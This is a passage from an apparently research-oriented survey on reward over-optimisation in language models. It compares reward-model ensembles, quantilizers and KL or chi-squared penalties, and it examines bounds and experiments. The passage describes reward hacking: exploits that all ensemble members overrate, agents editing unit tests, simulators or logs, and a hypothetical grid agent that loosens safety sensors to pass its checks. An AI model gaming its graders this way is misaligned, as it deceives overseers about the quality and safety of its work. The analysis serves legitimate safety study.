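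where v plays the part of the variance. For any positive t, e^(t × max ē) is no larger than the sum of e^(tē) over the K candidates. The expected largest error is therefore at most (log K)/t + tv/2, and choosing the best t gives √(2v log K). The selected answer's expected overstatement, which is its mean score minus its true quality, is at most this amount plus the members' average offset for the prompt. The expected loss in quality compared with the best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K), and the offset drops out because it is the same for every candidate.

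If the errors are normal, v equals σ² divided by the effective number of members. An ensemble with an effective size of 1.6 therefore has the same bound for about 1,600 candidates as a single member has for 100, because 100^1.6 is about 1,600. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding more members can raise the number of candidates to at most 10,000.

The bound grows slowly with K, but true quality doesn't necessarily fall as the overstatement grows. Independent normal errors, for example, never make it fall. The bound also holds only if v is large enough, and v may have to be much larger than the variance when errors are rare and large. In the toy case with exploits scored (3, 3, 3), the variance of the error is 1.7, but the smallest v that satisfies the assumption is about 18. For 100 candidates, the correct bound is then about 13, which is the full overstatement of an exploit,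 so designers learn nothing new from it. Using the variance instead would give about 4, well below the true average overstatement of 8.2.

Afrin and Shihab offer another bound that needs only a known range for the scores and two suitable references. They tested it on school mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers, and it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

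The theorem also covers candidates that a system proposes one at a time in response to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and are sub-Gaussian given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition, because each update moves the policy towards answers that the ensemble may have overrated.

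## What experiments with ensembles have found

The protection an ensemble gives depends on how much error its members share, which can't be determined from their scores alone. Researchers have therefore optimised language models against ensembles and measured the results with a separate judge. Ensembles usually did better than single reward models, but the members all overrated some of the same exploits.

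### Five copies of one reward model

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model design with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The comparisons covered 46,000 prompts.

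In one version of the experiment, the team also added noise by reversing 25 per cent of the labels at random, because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more. Each ensemble had five members, and the baseline was the average result of optimising against each member alone.

Best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500 reached a gold score about 30 per cent higher with an ensemble than with a single model. The gain was about 75 per cent when the labels were noisy (up to 70 in the abstract). There was no over-optimisation with the minimum or the variance rule, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

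These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Win rates don't depend on it. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' answers beat the single models' answers about 58 per cent of the time, whichever rule combined the scores. The table gives win rates for the smallest and largest proxies, also with noisy labels.

| Proxy size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance rule | Reinforcement learning, mean | Reinforcement learning, variance rule |
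|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the mean of five small models was hardly better than one of them. This is probably because optimising the mean moved the policy towards answers that some members rated much higher than others, like the toy exploit scored (11, 3, −5). With noisy labels, the variance between members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance rule.

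Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it and barely lowered the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference.

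The experiment also gives a reason to use an ensemble rather than carefully select one good model. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained without noise, the one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did, so developers who chose a single model by its validation loss could easily have chosen a worse one.

Two features of the design used by Coste and colleagues probably favour ensembles. First, they found over-optimisation in best-of-n hard to observe without label noise, so the large gains come from a setting with many random mistakes in the labels. Real annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a fluent answer, and these can mislead every member of the ensemble in the same way. Second, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's scores count as the truth even when they are wrong.

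Their sample answers show errors that such a measurement can miss. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself for a whole paragraph. Policies trained on ensembles repeated themselves less and gave shorter, more varied answers, but they still invented details. They put Seattle–Tacoma airport at 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, and at most one of these distances can be right.

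### Different pretraining and human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion later in 2023. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters on human judgements for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without unsupported claims. Each ensemble had five members, which either shared a pretrained model or came from separate pretraining runs. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data.

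Reward models for the same task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, for example, averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Larger differences appeared when one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries. It gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The first model's scores were therefore 0.53 points higher than those of the differently pretrained models, and models with the same pretraining shared more than half of that overstatement.

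This explains why separate pretraining led to better ensembles. The table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-n beat the initial policy, as scored by the larger reward model. Best-of-n used 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule.

| Task | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (n = 64) | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
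| Helpful replies (n = 32) | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

With PaLM 2 as the judge, single models also did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of ensembles with differently pretrained members over those with shared pretraining was significant only on the Reddit summaries.

Reinforcement learning applied more optimisation pressure to the ensembles. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty changed the larger reward model's average score for helpful replies as follows.

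| KL penalty | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stayed close to where it started and the choice of reward model hardly mattered. With a weak penalty, performance collapsed under the single reward model but declined only moderately under the ensemble whose members had different pretraining. The ensembles therefore allowed more optimisation before performance fell, but did not prevent the decline. The decline was larger when measured by PaLM 2 than by the larger reward model, probably because the larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and shared some of their errors.

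A single larger reward model may be as good a use of resources as an ensemble with a similar total number of parameters. On the same task, an ensemble of five separately pretrained models of 770 million parameters scored 2.29 with the mean rule, and one model of 3 billion parameters scored 2.32. Coste and colleagues found that the gains from ensembles and from larger reward models add up, so developers with enough resources can use both.

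The two studies disagree about how to combine scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between rules, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only for small reward models on Reddit summaries. Label noise may explain the difference. Random mistakes in the labels give individual ensemble members large errors, which cautious rules catch well. When individual errors are small, these rules mostly reject good answers.

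### Exploits that every member overrated

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for exploits that survived in ensembles with different pretraining, and found five. In the clearest, the helpful assistant began to write its answers as lists. Only about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, and annotators had rejected them about as often as they had preferred them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Three of the ensemble's five reward models had the same effect when used alone.

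The members did not learn to prefer lists from the data, so they must have extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the policy into those distant regions.

Other exploits exaggerated a weak pattern in the data. Annotators slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the post. On news articles, all the policies learned to write shorter summaries and leave out numbers, because the reward models checked only whether the article supported the summary, and a short, vague summary makes few claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, even when their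 members had different pretraining, because the easiest way to get a high score was the same for every member.

Later experiments found the same failure with language models as evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using other models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

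Whether a mixed ensemble catches an exploit depends on the exploit. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a deliberate flaw. In the professional pairs, which covered law, policy and compliance, the two answers had nearly the same length and structure. When the flaw was one type of fake or unsupported authority, six models preferred the sound answer at least 83 per cent of the time, but the other two did so only 34 and 44 per cent of the time. An ensemble of all eight would probably reject most answers with this flaw, which resembles the toy exploit with its invented source.

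Other flaws misled nearly all the models to some extent. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, no model preferred the sound answer more than 77 per cent of the time, and the average was 60 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. For one kind of broken reasoning, the average was 62 per cent. These figures don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs, so an ensemble could still do better than its average member. But they suggest that adding another open reward model is a poor defence against missing caveats.

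### Disagreement as a warning sign

If an ensemble's members disagreed mainly where they were wrong, developers could use disagreement to decide which answers a human should check. Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 with ensembles of language reward models and, according to Afrin and Shihab, found that the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. Collecting labels where the ensemble was most uncertain worked no better than collecting them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support that explanation.

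Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. Kohli's nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about once in 10,000 cases. A policy that searches for answers that every judge approves is much more likely to find an exploit than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

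Disagreement still has some use. The cautious rules in the experiments of Coste and colleagues worked because many exploits did divide the members.

### Judges from different families

Kohli also measured how much the shared errors reduced accuracy. A hundred people had answered each of the judges' questions, and Kohli counted the people's majority answer as correct. Kohli then simulated judges that matched the real judges' individual accuracies, overall and on harder or easier questions, but made independent errors.

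| Test | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% | 2.48 |

On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

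Part of the shared error may come from the questions. Kohli chose a third of them because people disagreed on them most. The majority answer to such questions is debatable, so judges who all give the minority answer appear to share an error but may not be wrong. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on RewardBench, whose pairwise preference questions are closer to a reward model's task.

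The best single judge's success is also less useful than it looks, because Kohli identified that judge from its results on the same questions, while developers have to choose in advance. Other researchers whom Kohli cites found that panels beat the average judge, which is a fairer comparison when nobody knows which judge is best.

Larger surveys have also shown that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60 per cent of the time, as Kohli reports.

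Afrin and Shihab measured the same effect in reward models used for best-of-n sampling. Four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidates per prompt, replacing one reward model with these four reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality by 33 per cent for one language model and 46 per cent for another. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10 and 16 per cent. Afrin and Shihab tested only one panel of four, so some of the improvement may come from the particular models in it.

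These figures also depend on the judge that supplies the reference. Afrin and Shihab used a reward model from a fourth family, whose own mistakes make the other models' errors look more alike than they are. The rankings from two such references had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two reasonable references can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which answers an ensemble overrated on open-ended tasks.

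### Every combination of five judges

Afrin and Shihab ran a second test with all 31 possible combinations of five reward models to separate the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which models were chosen. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics questions. The researchers used 200 questions to fit and calibrate the methods and kept 120 for the final test. They counted an answer as good only if it was correct, so they did not need a separate judge of quality.

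The five judges together selected correct answers more often than single judges did on average. The gain was 0.028 per question (95 per cent interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three extra correct answers in 120. The ensemble had a clearer effect on the scores, reducing the overstatement of the chosen answer by 0.107 on the calibrated scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). As in the earlier test, the accuracy of the ensemble's scores improved more than its choices did.

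No rule did much better than the plain mean at selecting correct answers. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 of the 120 questions, although about 44 had at least one correct candidate. The minimum, a penalty for uncertainty and weights based on the judges' covariance each selected a correct answer for 13. CARE, which is designed to model the causes of shared error, did so for 11. The judge that had looked best on the earlier questions did so for 9, so choosing a single judge in advance was no better than averaging all five.

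A difference of one question can't establish which rule is best. The test covers one task and one small language model, whose answers were right only about 3 per cent of the time. The paper is also a preprint. When correct answers are this rare, the judges mostly have to find a few good answers among many bad ones. A stronger model would more often produce several good answers along with a persuasive exploit, and the cautious rules might do better or worse in that case.

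### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five separate reward models needs five times as much computation to score an answer as a single model does. Sharing most of the network and giving each member only its own scoring layer or low-rank adapter can reduce this. Separate scoring layers can only weigh the same features differently, whereas adapters can change the features themselves.

Weight averaging merges the members of an ensemble into one network. Ramé and colleagues proposed this for reward models in 2024, in a method called WARM. Developers fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model and average each parameter across the copies. The merged network scores an answer in a single pass, so it needs no more computation than one reward model.

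A merged network gives only one score, so developers can no longer take the minimum of the members' scores or penalise disagreement between them. Weight averaging is meant to keep the merged score close to the members' mean, and if it does, the toy exploit scored (11, 3, −5) still beats a good answer. The merged copies also share their pretraining, which made ensembles less effective in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

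In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a network that have learned to specialise. They make eight copies of a fine-tuned language model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One copy, called the shared expert, is active for every token, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of the other seven. They train the network on preference data, then average the eight copies into one ordinary network, giving the shared expert a weight of 0.75 and learning the other weights from 1,000 comparisons.

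They compared this merged model with WARM and with four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or the variance rule. All the reward models started from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. With a single ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early in reinforcement learning and then collapsed. The merged model generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and the ensembles when training used four or six of the routed experts per token. Its gold score also declined after peaking but stayed well above the single model's.

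The comparison has weaknesses. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so the gold score can't reveal errors that come from those data. The reward models were also weak. In a separate test on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the single reward model picked the preferred answer only 44.6 per cent of the time, which is below chance. The ensembles scored about 55 per cent and the best merged model 57.6 per cent. With better reward models, merging might improve less on an ordinary ensemble.

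Merging the experts did not always help either. With six active experts, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then declined, while the unmerged model's generally rose throughout training. Results also varied with the weight given to the shared expert. A weight of 0.5 gave a higher final gold score than the default of 0.75, but at 0.1 the proxy score rose late in training while the gold score fell.

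## Comparing the three defences on the same problem

The table below compares the three defences. Conservative objectives have two columns because a lower bound on reward and a penalty for leaving a reference policy require different knowledge and fail in different ways.

| | Quantilizer | Pessimistic lower bound | Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Reward-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
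| What it limits | How much more often than the base distribution the system gives any answer | The credit an answer gets for a poorly supported score | Average distance from the reference policy | The influence of one reward model's mistakes |
| What designers must know | An upper limit on the base policy's average hidden cost | How wrong each estimate could be | That the reference policy is safe, and how widely hidden costs vary | That the members seldom make the same mistake |
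| Error it tolerates | Any pattern of overrating with a small base average | Random error on rarely labelled answers | Errors with light tails (KL) or finite variance (chi-squared) | Errors that only some members make |
| Error that defeats it | Exploits that are common in the base distribution, or good answers with low scores | The same mistake in many labels | Errors that are largest on the highest scores, especially with a KL penalty | Errors that all members share |
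| Running cost | At least 1/q draws per answer | A small extra network for each score | The reference model's probabilities during training | One pass per member for each score |
| Strongest evidence | A proof that no policy has a better guarantee | Proofs, and best-of-n tests on language models | Proofs for chi-squared, and gains in simulated control tasks | Repeated gains over single reward models |

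### One example, two kinds of error

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models scores the answers in the toy case, and every member gives ordinary answers 0 and good answers 2. The members give an exploit 11, 3 and −5 if they make different errors, and all give it 3 if they share an error. The second member gives exploits 3 in both cases, as the original proxy did, so methods that use only one reward model can use it as their proxy.

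When the ensemble members make different errors, a system that maximises the lowest of their three scores gives only good answers and averages a V of 2. When the members share the error, the system gives only exploits and averages −10. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks answers by the second member alone averages 0.80 in both cases.

The system can also combine the two defences by ranking answers by the ensemble minimum and then sampling from the top tenth. If the ensemble's models have different errors, exploits drop to the bottom of the ranking. The top tenth contains nine good answers for every ordinary one, and the average V is 1.8. If the models share an error, the ranking is the same as the original proxy's, and the average V is 0.80. The next table gives the average V for this combination and several others.

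| How the system chooses | One reward model, or an ensemble with shared errors | Ensemble minimum, different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | −10 | 2 |
| Best of 10 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | −3.10 | 1.69 |
| Chi-squared penalty, λ = 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.09 | 0.67 | 2 |

Choosing answers by the pessimistic lower bound gave results like those in the maximiser's row. It led to good answers and a score of 2 with 400 labels, but to exploits and a score of −10 with 10,000 labels from a flawed judge.

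If the members share the error with probability p, maximising the ensemble minimum gets 2 − 12p on average and the combined defence gets 1.8 − p. The combined defence is better whenever p is above about 1.8 per cent. Designers can rarely be sure that p is lower than that, because the ensemble's scores alone can't reveal a shared error. With q = 0.09 the combined defence does at least as well as the maximiser for every p, but choosing 0.09 requires knowing that exactly nine per cent of the base policy's answers are good.

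The combination works because the quantilizer limits exploits to at most ten per cent of the answers however the ensemble ranks them, and a good ensemble brings the figure close to zero. The drawback is that taking the minimum score underrates some answers. An excellent but unusual answer worth 5, with scores of 6, 4 and 0, ranks level with the ordinary answers, so the system rarely gives it. This underrating also reduces the quantilizer's guaranteed lower bound on V, but doesn't affect its limit on how often exploits appear.

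### How the example favours quantilizing

The toy case suits the quantilizer because the cut at q = 0.10 falls where the good answers end. If the base policy gave good answers only 4 per cent of the time, half of the top tenth would be ordinary answers, and the average V would be −0.2. If it gave good answers 20 per cent of the time, q = 0.10 would still give an average V of 0.80, but q = 0.21 would give 1.43.

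The share of exploits matters even more. Suppose exploits replace some of the good answers, and the two together still make up the top tenth. Ordinary answers are worth nothing, so the 0.1-quantilizer's average V is ten times the base policy's. If 2 per cent of the base policy's answers are exploits, it averages −0.04 and the quantilizer −0.4. If exploits fill the whole top tenth, the base policy averages −1 and the quantilizer −10, the same as a maximiser.

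The guarantee still holds in that case, but it is too weak to be useful. The average hidden cost under the base policy is 1.3, so the limit for q = 0.10 is 13, and the guaranteed V is 3 − 13 = −10. An ensemble whose members err differently would do much better, because it would rank ordinary answers above the exploits and the system would get 0.

A quantilizer therefore depends on exploits being rare in trusted behaviour, while an ensemble depends on its members disagreeing about them. Combining the two fails badly only if exploits are common and every member overrates them, but a flawed judge can cause both problems if developers also used its verdicts to train the base policy.

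### Experiments that test more than one defence

Among combinations of defences, using an ensemble with a KL penalty has the best evidence. Coste and colleagues found that a cautious ensemble prevented over-optimisation with a KL penalty twenty times weaker than a single reward model needed. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores affected how strong the penalty had to be. With noisy labels, the mean rule got its best final score with a penalty of 0.1, ten times the best penalty for the minimum and variance rules.

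Eisenstein and colleagues' results for helpful replies fit this pattern. Their ensemble, whose members had different pretraining, did best with half the KL penalty that suited a single reward model. An ensemble seems to let the policy move further before it starts to exploit errors, and the penalty keeps the policy from moving far enough to find the errors that the members share.

Dai and colleagues compared their penalty on unsupported tokens with several other methods, including a KL penalty on each token and two ensemble rules, one that takes the lowest reward in the ensemble and one that penalises disagreement. Their method's success suggests that where a penalty applies can matter more than its size. The experiment tested conservative objectives and ensembles but not quantilizers.

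*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares best-of-n and its soft version with a new way of limiting selection, Best-of-Poisson. This method picks a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. If the proxy scores are first converted to ranks between 0 and 1, an answer at rank x has a density ratio of (μx + 1)e^(μ(x−1)) relative to the base policy. The resulting policy is very close to the best KL-penalised policy, whose density ratio is proportional to e^(x/λ). When both have the same average rank, their KL divergences from the base policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. Developers can therefore imitate a KL-penalised policy by sampling, and change the strength of the penalty without retraining.

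Converting scores to ranks is itself a useful precaution. In the toy case, a KL penalty on raw scores never raises the average V above 0.083, because an exploit's score of 3 gives it a large advantage over a good answer's 2. The same penalty on ranks reaches 0.20, and Best-of-Poisson reaches 0.21 with 5.6 draws on average, but both are far below the best quantilizer's 0.80.

The paper also proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding the setting at which the true reward peaks. It needs true scores for a calibration sample, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge, so it doesn't help developers who have only the proxy. In a synthetic test with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, the researchers made the proxy misleading for the highest-scoring summaries. Even when this affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting did about 10 per cent better than ordinary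 best-of-n with roughly 50 or more draws.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem allows any bounded, non-negative true reward, which seems too broad. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.11 at n = 1, rises to 0.13 at n = 2, falls to 0.09 at n = 7 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 100. An algorithm designed for a single peak could stop at n = 2. Real reward models may usually produce one peak, but developers would have to check a wide range of settings to be sure.

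Yu and colleagues argue that a policy's distance from the reference policy is the wrong thing to limit. A chi-squared penalty treats equally rare answers alike, even if the reward model is more likely to misjudge some of them, and they consider it too conservative in practice. They also expect little from KL-based selection, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n and is therefore already small. They reject ensembles as too expensive, since organisations usually train only one reward model for each domain.

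Coste and colleagues, by contrast, say that ensembles take relatively little compute, because developers only have to fine-tune several copies of an existing model. The two teams are counting different parts of the work. Fine-tuning five copies takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger model, but every answer then needs five scores. The caution penalty of Yu and colleagues adds about as much work as scoring the answer once more.

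In practice, developers have mostly kept the simplest option, the KL penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many other regularisation methods have appeared in research and then vanished from the next generation of models. Their disappearance may reflect convenience more than how well they protect against over-optimisation, since developers often adopt such methods to stabilise an experiment and drop them once training works without them.

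None of these studies compares all three defences, but much of the material for a comparison exists. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* used the 12,600 answers per prompt that Coste and colleagues had published for 1,000 prompts, with the same gold reward model and proxies of the same size. Generating and scoring roughly that many answers took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. A new study could reuse the published answers, rank them by one reward model or by an ensemble, and return a random answer from the top fraction. That would test a quantilizer, an ensemble and a combination of the two on the same problem.

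### What happens as the search gets stronger

An ensemble can look reliable under a weak search and fail under a strong one. Suppose the members in the toy case catch nearly all exploits, but one answer in 100,000 is an exploit that gets a 3 from all of them. The next table shows how often best-of-n returns such an exploit when it ranks answers by the ensemble minimum.

| Draws | Share of answers that are shared exploits | Average V |
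|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | −5.59 |

A team that tested the ensemble with 100 draws per question would see almost perfect results, but with 100,000 draws the same system would do much worse than the base policy.

With the same ranking, an exact 0.1-quantilizer gives a shared exploit at most once in 10,000 answers and has an average V of 1.80, compared with 1.68 for a policy with a KL penalty of λ = 0.5. More computation doesn't change either policy. The protection lasts only as long as developers keep q or λ unchanged, and they have a reason to lower it when a system is more capable.

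### A theorem about proxies specified with few bits

A stronger agent can also bring about outcomes that its designers never considered. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They study consequentialist objectives, which depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

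Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two baselines. One is a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designers' goals, such as an untrained neural network controlling a robot. The robot will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The other is a capable agent that maximises a proxy unrelated to those goals. It may rearrange the world to do so, which is likely to be much worse. They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold s that lies between the two baselines' rewards.

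Let b be the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed proxy, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If the agent avoids catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward.

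For example, with s = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. Labelling the better of two answers gives at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The largest data set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000. These values of s, b and p are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to p.

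A simple case explains the factor of 1/p. Suppose all outcomes are divided into a million groups, and only the outcomes in one group are possible in the real environment. The designers don't know which group when they specify the proxy, but the agent finds out and aims for the highest-scoring outcome in that group. To be safe, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups, and each group requires its own few bits.

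The theorem also covers some of the defences. The minimum over an ensemble is itself a fixed proxy, and so is a pessimistic score that subtracts a width from each estimate. Neither can contain more information about the true reward than the labels used to build it, so the limit applies if a capable agent maximises either one. Quantilizers and penalties for leaving a reference policy avoid the theorem's conclusion because the agent no longer maximises the proxy.

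### How strong the assumptions are

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real designers can generalise from one outcome to others, and a second theorem allows for this by dividing outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are still independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the probability of reaching a group.

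Marklund and colleagues argue that p would probably remain tiny, but their argument assumes that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. In one group of outcomes, the agent stays switched off and life continues as before. This group includes a vast number of possible histories, and the agent can almost always bring about one of them by doing nothing. For this group p would be close to one, so a few bits would be enough to make the proxy safe, though perhaps not useful. Such a group may be hard to describe precisely, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

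The model also assumes that true rewards are independent of what is attainable, and that the proxy has no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides. But developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, which already contain a lot of information about human preferences and the world. The theorem is therefore more convincing as a description of a real danger than as an estimate of its size.

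A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns limited optimisation. They start from the best policies an agent could choose without any information, and apply a KL penalty for moving away from them. They prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy within that limit and some strength of penalty give a higher true reward than the starting policies. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

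The theorem gives no method for finding this proxy or penalty, and the gain may be tiny, as it was for the KL penalty in the toy case. With a given proxy, there may be no gain at all. When the penalty is very strong, the change in average V is roughly 1/λ times the covariance of U and V under the base policy. This covariance is 0.043 in the toy case, but it would be −0.013 if exploits were worth −12 instead of −10. Even the weakest KL-penalised optimisation would then lower average V. A 0.1-quantilizer would still raise it from 0.06 to 0.6, so the form of the limit on optimisation matters as well as its strength.

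Marklund and colleagues recognise that limiting capability also limits the system's usefulness. They also suggest that designers keep updating the proxy while the agent acts, partly by letting the agent ask about outcomes it is uncertain of. Pessimistic widths and ensemble disagreement could help choose those questions, though neither would reveal a shared error. Updating also carries a risk, because evaluators and policies that adapt to each other during training often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them, according to Wang and colleagues.

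### Agents graded by programs and tests

Developers often train and evaluate coding agents with programs, such as unit tests, which run code and check its output. Unlike a reward model, a test doesn't give confident prose a higher score, but it checks only part of what the designers want. According to Wang and colleagues, checking only final answers doesn't distinguish a sound derivation from a guess with invented reasoning. Agents that use tools can also rewrite the tests or interfere with the logs.

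Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts happen because safety sensors shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Marklund and colleagues compare this with recent reports of real agents that modified unit tests to improve their benchmark results.

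A pass-or-fail test changes how the defences compare, because honest and dishonest passes get the same score. Suppose that 90 per cent of an agent's attempts fail, 9 per cent pass honestly and 1 per cent pass by cheating, with the same true values as in the toy case. If best-of-n picks at random among the attempts that pass, its average V is 0.80 × (1 − 0.9^n), which rises towards 0.80 and never falls. With a KL penalty, one in ten passes is also a cheat, however small λ becomes, because the penalty multiplies the probability of every passing attempt by the same factor. In the limit, best-of-n, the KL penalty and the chi-squared penalty all give the same policy as a 0.1-quantilizer.

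This protection depends on honest solutions being fairly common. On a harder task where one attempt in 10,000 passes honestly and one in 100 passes by cheating, about 99 per cent of passing attempts are cheats. None of these methods can change that proportion, because the test does not distinguish honest passes from cheats. Even on the easier task, training without a penalty can raise the share of cheats above one in ten passes.

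Ensembles carry over only if the graders are different. Five copies of one test suite always agree, so they are no better than one grader. Hidden tests, a separate simulator and a human reviewer might catch different tricks. But if the agent can alter the computer that runs all the automatic checks, it can defeat those checks together. In that case, keeping one grader out of the agent's reach helps more than adding several graders it can tamper with.

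Statistical pessimism helps little here, because a repeatable test has no sampling error and so its widths are zero. Inverse reward design fits better. The designers wrote the tests with ordinary programming in mind, so the tests are weak evidence about how much they would mind an agent editing the simulator. An agent that plans for the worst plausible answer would leave the simulator alone. This argument relies on an analogy with the lava example and still needs to be tested on coding agents.

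Penalties for leaving a reference policy have the most relevant experimental support. Laidlaw and colleagues studied five settings, four of which used a programmed score as the proxy. In all four, policies trained with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures did better than the base policy. Carey's tests of quantilizers also used programmed scores, but plain imitation usually did as well as quantilizing. The main ensemble experiments all used learned reward models, so their results may not transfer to proxies that are programs or tests.

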